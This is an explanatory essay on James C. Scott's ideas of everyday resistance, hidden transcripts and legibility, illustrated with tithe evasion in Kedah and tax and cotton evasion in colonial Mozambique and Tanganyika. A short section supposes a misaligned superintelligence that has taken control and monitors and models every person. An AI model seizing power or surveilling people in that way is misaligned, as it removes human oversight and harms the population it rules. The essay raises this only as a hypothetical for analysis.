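# Everyday resistance under colonial rule, and whether it could survive superintelligent surveillance

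## What are everyday resistance, hidden transcripts and legibility?

Everyday resistance is a term in political science and anthropology for quiet, deniable acts that reduce what rulers or employers can take from people, such as working slowly, pretending to comply, pilfering or hiding part of a harvest. James C. Scott (1936–2024), a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale University, introduced it as a theoretical concept in 1985 and later added two more ideas. The hidden transcript is what subordinates say and do among themselves, out of their rulers' sight and hearing. Legibility is how far people, land and activity appear in records that a ruler can read and act on. Scott worked mainly on peasants in Southeast Asia, but his influence extended further. Vinthagen (2020), in *The Journal of Resistance Studies' Interview with James C Scott*, credits him with helping to inspire Subaltern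 Studies, a school of historians who rewrote the history of India and South Asia from below.

Scott started teaching during the Vietnam War and, as he told Vinthagen, shared the left's romantic enthusiasm for national liberation. He lost that enthusiasm as he noticed that peasant revolts were rare, that armies crushed nearly all of them, and that the few successful ones tended to produce a state that controlled peasants more tightly than the old one had. So he began studying what peasants did between revolts.

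### Sedaka

Scott (1985) studied everyday resistance in a rice-farming village of seventy households in Kedah, in north-west Malaysia. In *Weapons of the Weak*, he calls the village Sedaka, an invented name. He did the research from 1978 to 1980 and lived in the village for fourteen months of that time. Towards the end, he gave the villagers a short oral summary of his findings, and their objections changed his analysis.

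Sedaka had begun growing two rice crops a year in 1972. Combine harvesters arrived in 1976 and eliminated two-thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless labourers. Only the rich were getting richer, yet Scott saw little open conflict. The poor treated their richer neighbours with careful respect in public, but in private they gossiped about them, gave them rude nicknames and ruined their reputations. Some also stole rice.

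Scott's 1989 essay *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* defines peasant resistance as any act by which peasants intend to reduce or refuse claims made on them by higher classes (such as rent, tax or deference), or to press their own claims (such as to land, work, charity or respect). The definition requires intent but not success, so a plan that backfires still counts. A person can resist alone, or only in words, by slandering a landlord or refusing a demeaning label.

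Scott's list of everyday techniques is long and includes violence. It runs from foot-dragging, feigned ignorance and false compliance, through pilfering, poaching, smuggling and desertion, to sabotage, arson, slander, anonymous threats, and secret assault or murder. To show what these have in common, Scott pairs each quiet act with an open one that has the same aim. Squatters who slip onto an estate at night and people who invade it by day with a public claim both want land, and deserters and mutineers may both want a war to end. People who resist quietly don't seek recognition, and they give the authorities no organisation to ban and no leader to arrest.

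Small acts can add up. Scott cites the historian Armstead Robinson's estimate that as many as 250,000 men deserted the Confederate army or avoided conscription in the American Civil War. Nobody coordinated them. But Scott warns against romanticising such acts. He thought they were unlikely to do more than marginally affect the exploitation that peasants face, and historians such as Eric Hobsbawm and Eugene Genovese rated them lower still.

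Much of the safety in these acts comes from deniability. Intent is hard to prove when the act could equally be the result of accident, ignorance or fatigue. Scott compares two tenants who owe their landlord the same back rent. One is merely late, while the other has announced that he will not pay because the land is his by right. The landlord loses the same amount either way, but only the late tenant can back down without having challenged anyone. Speech can be deniable too. Arsonists in eighteenth-century France threatened rich farmers with phrases such as "I will light your pipe", whose meaning everyone understood but the speaker could deny.

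### Why neighbours have to keep quiet

Deniability protects people from outside officials but offers little protection from neighbours, who know whose field is bigger than the register shows and who came home last night with a rabbit. So Scott treats silence among neighbours as a condition of nearly every technique on his list. A slave who pilfers depends on the other slaves not to report it. A poacher needs the whole village to keep quiet, because a gamekeeper can watch only a small part of a forest and needs witnesses for the rest.

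Scott told Vinthagen that those witnesses do not come forward, and that game wardens never manage to get one villager to testify against another. He took this as evidence that poaching from an aristocrat's land was about more than food. The same villagers would beat a man who stole from them. In *Resistance without Protest and without Organization*, Scott (1987) briefly mentions a similar case from French records, in which disguised peasants sacked a tithe collector's granary in Haute-Savoie in 1736 and no witness against them could be found.

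Everyday resistance doesn't require meetings or a membership list. People who have grown up together share a sense of which claims on them are unfair and know the same ways round them, and each person runs less risk as more of the others join in. Scott calls this a form of coordination and suggests that peasants have favoured it because outsiders find it so hard to observe. Most of the techniques would stop working if neighbours began to inform on each other, or if a ruler no longer needed their testimony, almost regardless of how skilfully someone hid the grain.

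### The tithe in Kedah

The clearest case from Scott's fieldwork is the *zakat*, an Islamic tithe of one-tenth of the gross harvest, which farmers pay in kind for charity and religious education. Giving it was local and voluntary in Kedah until 1960, when the provincial authorities centralised it and ordered farmers to register their acreage and yields so that officials could enforce collection.

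The farmers had several complaints about the new tithe arrangement. Scott explains that the tithe fell on whoever cultivated the rice land, so landlords who did no farming owed nothing, and neither did businessmen, officials or growers of other crops. The village collector was also the local strongman of the ruling party. The tithe was meant for charity, but not one sack had ever come back to the village for its poor.

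Opposition was so general in the villages Scott studied that he had little trouble learning how people evaded the tithe. He describes four methods:

1. Some farmers, smallholders and tenants especially, refused to register their land at all.
2. Others registered fewer acres, or a smaller crop, than they really had.
3. Some of these went further and handed over less rice than even their false declarations required.
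4. The rice that did reach the collector was the worst they had. It was damp or sprouting, or they had mixed it with straw and stones, so that a sack held much less edible grain than its weight suggested.

On average, farmers delivered less than one-fifth of the ten percent tithe they owed, or fewer than 2 sacks from a harvest of 100. This figure comes from a local sample that Scott calls "probably representative", so it is strong evidence about a few villages and weaker evidence about the whole of Kedah. Farmers did not riot or petition against the tithe. It officially remained in force, and an outsider could have noticed the shortfall only by comparing actual yields with receipts.

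Scott argues that this was more than ordinary tax dodging, though material interest was plainly part of it. Most of the same villagers went on giving a private tithe to poor relatives, neighbours, religious teachers and harvest labourers, which people who only wanted to keep their rice would probably not have done. When combine harvesters replaced hand labour, the larger farmers cut their customary gifts to harvest workers, and thefts of rice from those farmers rose. According to Scott, poor villagers joked that the stolen rice was a private zakat "that one takes for oneself".

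### Why the state let it go

Scott has little doubt that the government would have collected more if it had prosecuted thousands of people, raised the penalties and hired more enforcement staff. He notes that the religious courts charged only two villagers with non-payment in two decades, and that both belonged to the opposition party.

Scott's main explanation is electoral. The ruling party was competing for rural Muslim votes and judged that it would lose too many by cracking down. Money mattered as well. By the Zakat Office's own accounts, paying the collectors and central staff took the equivalent of 22 percent of the proceeds in 1970, before any serious attempt at enforcement. Malaysia drew most of its revenue from import and export duties, company taxes and excise, so it could manage without the rice. Scott also suggests that there may have been a tacit bargain in the village. People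 suspected the collector of skimming some of the tithe, and perhaps they kept quiet about it in return for his silence about their own evasion.

The electoral explanation is weaker than it looks in the 1989 essay. Decades later Scott told Vinthagen that Malaysia's elections at the time were "fake" and that nobody imagined the ruling party could lose power. Both accounts can be true if the party was safe in office but still disliked losing rural votes. In that case, the prospect of losing votes was a milder deterrent, and the cost of collection and the small value of the grain probably explain more than Scott allowed.

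The farmers of Kedah owed much of their success to a ruler who did not want the rice very badly. Scott compares them with Soviet peasants, who used much the same methods against a government that was prepared to wreck its own agriculture to stop them. In 1929–30 the peasants hid, sold or destroyed grain and livestock until the state could no longer get the deliveries it demanded. Stalin, who described their methods as a "quiet" war on Soviet power, responded with full collectivisation. The deportations, executions and famine that followed killed ten million people, by an estimate Scott considers conservative.

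Kedah is a postcolonial case. Malaysia had been independent for about two decades when Scott arrived, and the officials whom the farmers deceived were Malaysians. But Scott writes in *Weapons of the Weak* that flight and tax evasion have limited the reach of states "whether precolonial, colonial, or independent". He gives the example of British Malaya, where the government tried in the 1920s and 1930s to stop peasants from growing rubber in competition with the plantations and had only modest success. Unlike Malaysia's government, colonial governments seldom needed peasants' votes, but they too had to pay for inspectors and courts and decide which revenues were worth the trouble.

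### What people say when the ruler is away

Scott already uses the phrase "hidden transcript" in the book on Sedaka, partly about himself, since he had spent months holding back what he thought among people whose goodwill he needed. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he turned it into a general theory that covers slaves and serfs as well as peasants.

The theory starts from the public transcript, which *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009) quotes Scott as defining as "the open interaction between subordinates and those who dominate". This interaction shows a great deal of deference, but Scott thinks it is unsafe to conclude that people accept their position, and more so the harsher the regime. *Thought Provokers* quotes a line from the book, "The more menacing the power, the thicker the mask". People who resist in secret, such as poachers, have good reason to appear deferential.

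The hidden transcript usually forms where people in the same position can talk without their superiors present, such as in slave quarters, in a tavern or on the steps of a poor man's house. Scott believed that all but a few extreme systems of rule leave some such place. People there grumble, but they also tell trickster stories in which a small animal (a mouse-deer in Malaysia) outwits a strong one. Scott reads these stories as both disguised aggression and practical advice. People also work out what would be fair and learn what their neighbours think. When a Kedah farmer put stones in a sack, he already knew that his neighbours thought the tithe was unjust and would say nothing.

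The boundary between the public and hidden transcripts moves. Scott describes how an unusually angry or reckless person tests the limit of what a master will tolerate by saying something in front of him. If no punishment follows, others say it too, and the limit has shifted. Likewise, when gamekeepers punish the taking of rabbits less often, more people take them, until taking them starts to look like a right. Even a patient ruler therefore has some reason to care about small offences, because ignoring them may lead to larger ones later.

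### What the ruler can read

Scott's third idea came from looking at the same struggle from the government's side. He had wondered why states in Southeast Asia and elsewhere kept trying, and failing, to settle people who moved around, such as slash-and-burn hill farmers. Reason's *How to Think Like the Ruling Class* quotes him as saying that he came to see these efforts as attempts to make a society legible, so that officials could tax it, conscript from it and prevent rebellion in it. First Things' *Legibility* quotes his description of the premodern state as "partially blind" because it knew very little about its subjects' wealth, their land and harvests, where they lived or even who they were. Eliason's notes on *Seeing Like a State* list remedies that include permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and cadastral surveys, which are official records of who holds which piece of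 land.

Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, explains legibility with an example from forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber their forests would yield each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail of the matching colour into every tree they passed. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftover nails gave the number of trees of each size. From this sample, a forester could estimate the timber in the whole forest. Mathematicians then worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained.

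The foresters then changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of the same age. In the extreme case, a chief forester could understand the forest from the tables without leaving his desk. The new forests paid very well for one generation of trees, about eighty years, but badly in the next, because the planners had ignored almost everything about a forest except the wood. They had also ignored the people living nearby, who lost grazing, food and medicines.

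Those people went on using the forest. They grazed animals, made charcoal and took firewood because, as Scott notes, the woods were too large to police. The foresters had good records of the trees but poor records of who was in the forest. Legibility always applies to particular things, so a ruler may know a harvest to the nearest sack without knowing who hid the rest or what they said about it afterwards.

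Together, the three books suggest a causal chain. Where a ruler's records are thin, people have times and places that nobody in authority observes. A hidden transcript develops there, and it supplies the grievances, the methods and the confidence in other people's silence that everyday resistance needs. This chain is a reconstruction, but much of it appears in Scott's 1989 essay. He writes that quiet resistance does best where supervision is hardest, and that a state can tax imported luxury cars at a port far more easily than it can collect an income tax from peasants.

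Everyday resistance also makes a society less legible. Every farmer in Kedah who registered too few acres made the land register a little less accurate. Scott makes a related point against economists who treat the cost of enforcement as a given. He argues that it is high largely because communities have found ways to raise it.

Poor records were only part of what protected the farmers in Kedah, and the chain leaves out two other protections that better records alone would not have removed. One was toleration, a ruler's choice to leave known evasion unpunished because punishing it is too much trouble or the evasion matters too little. The farmers also had some leverage, the power that subordinates have when the ruler needs something they can withhold, in this case votes.

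### The same question about a superintelligence

The rulers Scott describes were all human, and they depended on other humans to count, inspect and inform. A superintelligence, which does not exist today, would be an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would be misaligned if it pursued goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests.

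Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence has taken control, that people survive under it, and that it can monitor and model all of them. It is then their overseer, meaning whoever watches and rules a population. Monitoring means recording what people do and say, and modelling means inferring from those records what they think, intend or will do next. A tithe official in Kedah who took the trouble could have compared yields with receipts. This overseer would know, without anyone's testimony, which farmer put the stones in the sack and which neighbours saw him do it, and it might have predicted the act before he had fully decided on it.

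Under those assumptions, people could no longer rely on the ruler's ignorance. Whether they could rely on anything else would depend on whether the overseer needed something from them that they could withhold, and whether it had any reason to tolerate small evasions it detected.

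## How did colonial subjects hide crops, labour and people?

Colonial governments demanded crops, labour and cash from their subjects, and what people hid depended on the demand. A woman who had to grow cotton could hide how little effort she put into it, and a man who owed a head tax (a fixed tax on each liable person) could hide from officials. Historians of Portuguese Mozambique and British Tanganyika have enough evidence to show what the rulers demanded, how people responded and how officials reacted. They know less about how people fled across colonial borders, though very large numbers did.

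### Cotton in Mozambique

In the mid-1930s Portugal decided to make its colonies grow enough cotton for the whole empire. In Mozambique, forced cotton growing lasted from 1938 to 1961. According to the publisher's description of Isaacman's *Cotton is the Mother of Poverty* (1996), a history of those years, Portuguese officials forced nearly a million peasants to grow the crop. The figure is only a rough guide to the scheme's scale. Officials also told the growers where to live, how to organise their work and whom to trade with. A few growers prospered, but most earned next to nothing and some faced famine.

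Labour was already scarce when the scheme began. Mines and farms elsewhere in southern Africa recruited many Mozambican men, and many other people had left to escape Portuguese rule. *Tawani, Machambero!* (Vail and White, 1978) describes how Sena Sugar Estates, the colony's largest employer, protected its supply of workers. The company arranged for only women to grow cotton on the lower Zambezi, which left the men free for its sugar fields. Other employers copied the arrangement in the 1940s.

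Women in some nearby areas had to grow rice instead. Vail and White use farm data from the Gambia to estimate that one woman's half-hectare allotment took 770 hours of work in a season. They describe cotton as very labour-intensive too. These women still had to feed their families, so any time they kept back from the company's crop was time they could spend on their own crops.

In *Mozambique*, Isaacman and Isaacman (1983) judge that secretly withholding some labour was the most widespread form of defiance among peasants and rural workers under Portuguese rule. They used interviews as well as Portuguese records, which matters because a successful slowdown leaves little trace in official reports.

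Workers on the sugar estates recalled that some of their colleagues feigned illness, claimed a line of cane that someone else had cut, or bought off the African overseers with favours. The overseers could not watch every man all day, so they relied on a chalk X on a man's tools to show that he had finished his day's task. Some workers stole chalk and marked their own tools.

In the 1920s, European planters in the south complained of the "unreliability" and "ignorance" of labourers who broke equipment, pilfered and worked slowly. This reputation for ignorance probably protected the labourers who broke their tools on purpose.

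People also kept back some of the harvest. The state set the prices of rice and cotton artificially low, and rice growers ate much of their crop. Officials in Tete, in the north-west, repeatedly complained that local grain ended up in Southern Rhodesia and Nyasaland (now Zimbabwe and Malawi), where it sold for more. Some people hid foreign objects in the sacks they took to market, much as farmers in Kedah did with their tithe rice. Others pilfered goods from one warehouse and sold them to another.

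### The roasted seed

During the cotton years, some growers roasted their seed so that it wouldn't sprout. A grower could plant it in full view of an overseer and appear to obey him, but she would have no cotton to weed or pick. In one version of the story, officials saw the bare ground and concluded that the soil was unsuitable for cotton.

Isaacman and Isaacman support the first part of this, writing that growers "often" roasted a portion of their seed before planting it, let the crop rot in the ground, or scattered it in the bush. They give no count and name no district, so "often" could mean anything from a few growers in each village to most of them. Roasting only a portion makes sense, because a bare field next to a neighbour's green one would have attracted attention, while patchy germination could happen to anyone.

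The claim about the soil is much less certain. Isaacman and Isaacman mention no official reaction to the roasted seed, but they quote an official in northern Mozambique in the 1950s who suspected the growers rather than the land. He complained that Africans there "continually fabricated excuses" for not having sown any cotton, and that the excuse that year was a lack of rain.

This official already thought that people were lying to him, but he could not show that a particular grower had received enough rain to sow. Deniability could therefore protect people even from an official who did not believe them. It probably protected them less in Mozambique than in Kedah, though, because the colonial authorities in Mozambique beat people in public for paying their taxes late, and an official who felt sure enough may not have waited for proof.

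Sometimes the growers refused openly. In 1947, 7,000 women at Buzi went on strike and refused the cotton seed the administrator had ordered his staff to hand out. They said that with their men away on the sugar plantations, they didn't have the time or labour to grow both cotton and food. The administrator offered to exempt pregnant women and mothers of more than four children, which Isaacman and Isaacman call a token compromise. Growers in Gaza, in the south, organised large boycotts in 1955 and 1958 and continued them until officials agreed to raise prices.

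Because the women of Buzi refused openly, they could state their reason and demand an answer, which people who secretly roasted seed could not do. But refusing openly also showed the administrator exactly who they were.

### Songs in front of the overseer

When people did not dare to hold back work or crops, they could still criticize their rulers in songs and carvings. The Chope of southern Mozambique had a repertoire of songs against the colonial regime and its tax official. Labourers at Sena Sugar Estates sang obscene songs about Paiva, a European overseer they hated. Makua and Makonde artists in the north carved figures mocking European and African state officials.

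Scott's hidden transcript usually develops out of the rulers' hearing, but the overseer could hear these work songs without understanding them. Anyone who knew the language and was willing to translate could have exposed the singers.

Vail and White treat the songs as historical documents about how the forced-crop system worked. They collected the songs, almost all from women, in villages on the north bank of the Zambezi in 1975 and 1976. The system had ended in 1961 and the songs were already fading from memory, so the songs are better evidence of what the women resented than of the exact words they sang in the fields.

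People could speak more plainly in churches that Africans ran independently of the European missions. Isaacman and Isaacman report that there were 76 of these churches in 1918 and more than 380 twenty years later. Most limited their opposition to verbal criticism, and some expected God to destroy the colonial order. But the government could infiltrate them. Its infiltrators in one Methodist church reported that members attacked the regime in services and at secret meetings.

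### The head tax in Njombe

Britain took Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, from Germany after the First World War. *‘Evading the Tax Collector’* (Chaula and Kangalawe, 2024) uses officials' letters and annual reports to study how people in Njombe, a district in the southern highlands, responded to the head tax.

Every able-bodied man in Njombe district aged 18 or over was liable for tax. From the financial year 1928/29 the rate was 8 shillings a year across the district, plus 2 shillings for a man with more than one wife. Njombe had no significant cash crop and little livestock to sell, so most men earned the tax money on plantations and in mines elsewhere. From the 1920s to the early 1960s, at least a fifth of the district's adult men were away working.

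Chaula and Kangalawe argue that this was partly what the government wanted. The tax helped pay for local administration, but it also pushed men into wage labour. When the Pangwa, one of the district's three main peoples, asked for a lower rate in 1939, the Provincial Commissioner refused and told them to find work on European pyrethrum farms.

The government enforced the tax with paperwork. Local authorities under African chiefs kept registers of taxpayers and their property. A man who had paid received a ticket, which he had to show whenever an official asked. Only European officers could grant exemptions, and a man who claimed one for old age also had to be poor.

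Many young, unmarried men went to the towns and stayed there until the tax season ended. When a collector asked after one of them, relatives and friends would answer *Huyu amekwenda Mbeya*, "this one has gone to Mbeya". In 1935 the District Officer called this a common response that people used to protect each other. He admitted that it was hard to find out whether a man had gone to Mbeya or was hiding close to home.

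The excuse that a man had left to find work was believable because it was so often true. A large share of the men had left the district to earn money for the tax, so it was hard to tell who had only gone as far as the next valley.

Other people moved to where the tax was lower. In 1935 the rate was 8 shillings in Njombe but 5 in neighbouring Songea, and nobody had clearly defined the boundary between them. The District Officer complained that many Pangwa taxpayers were moving across. In 1939 a chief, Pangamahuti Mbeyela, reported that all the elderly people on one border of his area had moved to Uhehe, where people could get a permanent exemption for old age alone. He may have exaggerated, since he was asking the government to start taxing the elderly in Uhehe too.

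Those who stayed could try to look poor. An elderly man, Kinyamukono Kimbawala, told the authorities in 1941 that the cattle in his compound belonged to his sons. Such claims often failed because chiefs and headmen usually knew who owned which animals. When five old men pleaded poverty in 1939, Pangamahuti investigated, found that they had cattle and goats, and handed them over to the District Officer.

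Taxpayers could also bribe headmen to help them evade tax. The District Officer reported in 1934 that headmen were taking bribes to list taxpayers as absent or dead. In 1940, 26 men in Ukinga allegedly gave their headman 2 shillings each and some local beer to warn them when the tax clerks were coming. A court messenger went to fetch the headman for questioning and found him drinking with the defaulters, who ran away.

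The District Officer thought headmen were easy to bribe because the government didn't pay them. Some may have been paid, though, since the authorities had cut headmen's pay along with the chiefs' two years earlier.

### People hid whatever the tax counted

People in Mozambique evaded taxes in similar ways, and their methods depended on what the tax collector counted. In Inhambane, where the Portuguese taxed huts, extended families crowded into a single hut and claimed it was their only one. Elsewhere, husbands hid their junior wives or passed them off as sisters-in-law or as the wives of friends who had gone away to work. Young adults claimed to be minors, and some moved into the huts for younger children while the collectors were in the village.

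Whole villages sometimes left before a collector arrived. An official in Quelimane admitted that he did not know how often six or more adults had fled, leaving only someone blind, ill or old, who was exempt. Women told collectors that their husbands were dead, and the husbands came back after the collectors left. Isaacman and Isaacman infer that neighbouring villages warned each other.

Officials in both colonies knew that people were evading the tax, but they had difficulty finding the right person and making him pay. In Mozambique, African police known as *sipais* intimidated villages and blocked the routes out of them. The authorities jailed late payers for six months to a year, and soldiers in Nyasa Company territory arrested women and held them until their husbands or fathers paid. Even so, the governor of Inhambane complained in 1909 that tax resistance cost much time and money.

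In Njombe, officials fined tax defaulters, imprisoned them or put them to work. Paul Munyigule, who had not paid for three years and could not pay, was put to hard labour on public works in 1941. Mbugani Mwalwanji went to prison in 1940. Officials put him to work on his release, and he deserted after five days. Women did not owe the head tax, but chiefs in Ukinga tried to collect it from the wives of men who had been away for more than a year.

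The chiefs had their own reason to look for evaders, because part of the tax they collected paid their salaries. When collections fell short in 1932, the authorities withheld 75 percent of the pay of chiefs, subchiefs and headmen for three months. The District Officer told them that this was not a punishment, but it meant that a neighbour's evasion cost a chief money. In Kedah most people seem to have had good reasons to keep quiet about each other, but in Njombe the government paid some of the people who knew most about evasion to report it. Taxpayers paid others to keep quiet.

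### How many men in Njombe evaded the tax?

Chaula and Kangalawe report that the 1928/29 register listed 30,644 taxpayers. 21,361 people paid in 1931 and only 17,889 in 1932. If everyone on the old register still owed the tax, about 30 percent failed to pay in 1931 and about 42 percent in 1932.

Those percentages are not evasion rates. The register was out of date, and the District Officer admitted in 1930 that it wrongly included hundreds of names. It would also have missed any man who had avoided registering. By 1931 the Great Depression had eliminated many of the jobs Njombe depended on, and men were coming home from the sisal plantations without having found work. The totals don't distinguish men who hid from the collector from men who didn't have 8 shillings, and often the District Officer couldn't either.

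There is good evidence that some individuals evaded the tax for a long time. Panda Ngoya, a young man from Mtwango, had never paid it when his chief arrested him in 1939. But the evidence comes mainly from officials' files, so it mostly describes people who were caught or complained about.

People's motives for evading tax are also unclear. Chaula and Kangalawe see the evasion as part of a wider African resentment of colonial rule. That fits the two men in Wanging'ombe who confronted the collectors every year, but it fits the Pangwa in Songea less well, since they seem to have been looking for a tax they could afford. Scott had some evidence of motive in Kedah, where farmers who cheated on the official tithe kept giving a private one. Chaula and Kangalawe offer no such evidence for Njombe, and a shortage of money would explain many of their cases.

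### Flight

Adas (1981), in *From Avoidance to Confrontation*, studied peasants in Southeast Asia before and during colonial rule, especially in Java and Burma. He uses the term avoidance protest for ways discontented people reduce their hardships while minimizing clashes with their oppressors. Flight is his main example, and he also includes withdrawal into religious sects. Adas thinks people in many societies, and perhaps in most preindustrial ones, used avoidance more often than confrontation. He complains that historians had paid far more attention to revolts.

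Adas points to a few exceptions, including A. I. Asiwaju's 1976 article on migration from Ivory Coast and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) before 1945. Both French colonies bordered the Gold Coast, a British colony that is now Ghana. A man who settled on the British side escaped French conscription and taxes. Asiwaju's title calls these migrations a revolt, which is a strong claim, because people also cross borders to earn more or to join relatives.

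The numbers are clearer for Mozambique. Isaacman and Isaacman cite an estimate that more than 100,000 Mozambicans had resettled in Nyasaland by 1919. About twenty-five years later, an official census there counted more than 380,000 Mozambican immigrants. Isaacman and Isaacman believe that by 1960 probably more than half a million people had escaped Portuguese rule.

A census of immigrants doesn't record why they came, so some of these people may not have been fugitives, but others clearly were. Portuguese authorities in the south reported that large numbers of Africans were leaving "because of cotton", and that many had set fire to their huts before they went.

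Flight was easier for some people than for others. Most of those who left alone were men, who had better chances of finding work abroad. Women usually had children to feed and were more reluctant to leave except in a group. Old people had stronger ties to the land and were less likely to survive the journey. Flight was easiest for people who lived near a border, since they could move back and forth and avoid the tax on both sides.

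Some people who wanted to stay near home hid in mountains and coastal swamps instead, and a few of their communities stayed free throughout the colonial period. Pruan Hassan lived in one near Meloco in the north, which the Portuguese knew about but could not clear. He described an attack in the 1950s in which the defenders waited until the soldiers were halfway up the mountain and then rolled boulders down on them. Others hid in caves. The soldiers lit fires at the entrances to suffocate them, but the caves were deep and nobody died.

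Adas saw peasant protest in Southeast Asia moving from avoidance towards confrontation under colonial rule. Mozambique seems to have moved the other way for several decades. Isaacman and Isaacman found that banditry and rebellion were most frequent before the 1920s, and suggest that closer surveillance and more intimidation then contained both. People kept withholding labour and fleeing, though border patrols may have reduced flight in the 1950s. Confrontation returned in 1964, when FRELIMO, the Mozambican liberation movement, began an armed struggle. Closer surveillance may therefore push people towards revolt in some places and away from it in others, perhaps depending on whether they can still resist quietly and whether they have any chance of winning a fight.

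### What was hidden in each case

The table sorts the practices in Mozambique and Njombe by what people were trying to keep from the ruler. This sorting is a reconstruction, and some practices belong in more than one row.

| What people hid | How they hid it | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Leaving before the collector came, posing as a minor, hiding a wife, bribing a headman to report an absence | An accurate register, a search, or a headman who told the truth |
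| Output | Eating or smuggling the crop, calling cattle a son's property, putting foreign objects in sacks | A count of fields and animals, checks on sales, or opening the sacks |
| Effort | Feigning illness, forging chalk marks, claiming another man's cane | Continuous watching |
| Intent | Roasting seed, blaming the rain, claiming to have lost a tax receipt | A confession, an informer, or a pattern across many excuses |
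| Opinion | Singing in a language the overseer didn't know, talking in independent churches | A translator or an informer |

Colonial subjects hid people, output and effort that someone in the right place could have seen or counted. The Portuguese could have found a hidden wife with a good census, and an overseer who watched one cane-cutter all day would have known how much he cut. People understood how useful such records were to the authorities, and some refused to appear in them. Starting in 1916, several thousand domestic workers in Lourenço Marques, the colonial capital, refused to comply with registration laws for almost two years, even though the police arrested more than 2,000 of them.

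Intent is harder to detect than physical sabotage. An official who dug up seed from a bare cotton field might have found that it had been roasted, but he could not have learned by inspection why another grower had sowed late.

An official could learn more by comparing excuses. When Chief Pangamahuti questioned Zuberi bin Akilimali in 1940, Zuberi said that he had paid his tax for 1933 and 1938 in Iringa, the next district, and had lost both receipts. A man might lose one receipt, but losing two from the same place, five years apart, was harder to believe. Zuberi ran away when he heard that the chief meant to take him to the district office, and the District Officer in Njombe then wrote to his counterpart in Iringa about the case.

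Flight across a border fits none of the rows because it didn't depend on hiding. The British counted the Mozambicans in Nyasaland in a public census, and the Portuguese knew roughly where they had gone. The migrants were safe from Portuguese labour and tax demands because they now lived under British rule.

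## Why did colonial rulers know so little?

The officials in Mozambique and Njombe often lacked facts any neighbour could have given them, such as which hut a man slept in or whether he had really gone to Mbeya. This was partly because there were very few officials. They also depended on interpreters and chiefs who had their own interests, and they recorded what they learned in categories that did not match how people lived. Governments that wanted to know more tried surnames, land surveys and identity papers, and later roads and aircraft, with mixed results.

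### Too few officials

In the late 1930s about 3,000 European administrators governed almost 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, used staff lists and other official publications to count administrators, and compared their numbers with the African population of 33 colonies. He included only the men who ran provinces and districts, because specialists in the technical departments worked mostly in the towns.

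Kenya had one administrator for every 18,697 Africans, and Nigeria had one for every 56,428. In Niger, a French colony, the figure was 203,076. If an administrator in Nigeria had spent an entire working year of 2,000 hours talking to people, he would have had about two minutes for each person. In practice he would have had less, because these counts of administrators included men who were ill or on leave.

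The ratios are rough and depend on who counts as an administrator. For the Belgian Congo, historians had long cited a ratio of one to 35,000, based on 316 senior officials. Richens adds 412 lower-ranking European agents, whose work included taking censuses, and gets one to about 15,000. He leaves out the Portuguese colonies, which had a different administrative structure, so he gives no comparable figure for Mozambique.

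The colonial governments were short of staff because Europe spent very little on ruling Africa. Britain could have sent more officers to Njombe if it had paid for them. The District Officer there could probably have traced any one missing taxpayer in a week, but he could not do that for thousands of men.

### Interpreters, clerks and chiefs

An official who didn't speak the local language knew only what an interpreter told him. Colonial governments employed Africans as clerks, translators and messengers, but Richens found no African serving as an administrator proper before the Second World War. Many conversations between an administrator and a farmer must therefore have included a third person, who had to go on living among the farmer's neighbours. The overseers on the Mozambican sugar estates could hear songs about themselves, but nobody could record the singing and have a machine translate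 it later.

Chiefs supplied much of the rest. Whatever the official theory, there were too few officials to govern without them. Britain made a doctrine of indirect rule, governing through existing local authorities, but French practice was often much the same. In 1902 the French officer Hubert Lyautey recommended that traditional chiefs keep direct charge of policing, justice and tax collection as far as possible.

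The chiefs who collected the tax were also the main source of information about who owed it. In Njombe, both chiefs and headmen had money at stake in what they reported. The District Officer received their reports as entries in the same register and had little to check them against.

Officials had similar trouble when they asked about custom. British administrators had instructions to trace a people's history and institutions before reorganising them. Disputes over land and chieftaincy often turned on what was traditional, so anyone with a claim had good reason to supply a tradition that supported it. One official in what is now Ghana complained that people knew little about ancient tradition but had turned the manufacture of new traditions into "a rural industry". It was hard to check a chief's account, because the people who knew enough to contradict him were often rivals with claims of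 their own.

### Categories that did not fit

Colonial officials sorted their subjects into tribes and applied a separate customary law to each. Before colonial rule, many African communities had contained several ethnic groups and welcomed outsiders, who added to the labour force and the leader's prestige. In Kenya the division between the Kikuyu and the Maasai was fluid, and many Maasai gave up herding to take refuge among neighbouring farmers and hunters. An officer who wrote "Maasai" beside a man's name was treating as permanent an identity that the man could change within his lifetime.

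Colonial officials then made the category more accurate by turning loose boundaries into policed borders, which made it harder for people to leave. Prussian foresters had done something similar when they replanted the forest to match their tables. Richens warns against overstating this, because the British often deliberately left customary law unwritten to keep it flexible.

Households did not always fit the records either, as the crowded huts of Inhambane showed.

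Even a good local name can be useless to an outsider. In the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott gives the example of a road between the American towns of Durham and Guilford. People who live near a road to Durham may well call it the Durham Road, which shows where it goes, and their neighbors know which road they mean. An ambulance dispatcher who covers the whole area has to ask "Which Durham Road?", so the state gives the road a number, Route 77. Colonial officials had the same problem with the names of villages, fields and people.

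### How to get a population figure wrong

The census was the most ambitious attempt to avoid relying on chiefs and local names. Between the late nineteenth century and about 1960, colonial governments in Africa repeatedly tried to count their subjects for taxation, conscription and policy. *Contested Numbers* (Serra and Jerven, 2021) lists the usual difficulties: too few staff, too little money and people who did not want to be counted. Officials attributed this reluctance to superstition, "cultural taboos" and fear of taxation. The fear of taxation was reasonable, since taxation was one purpose of the counts.

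An official without the staff for a door-to-door count could estimate the population by multiplying the number of taxpayers on a tax register by an assumed number of people per taxpayer. For example, the Njombe register of 1928/29 listed 30,644 taxpayers. An official who assumed four people per taxpayer would get a population of 122,576, though there is no evidence that anyone did this particular sum.

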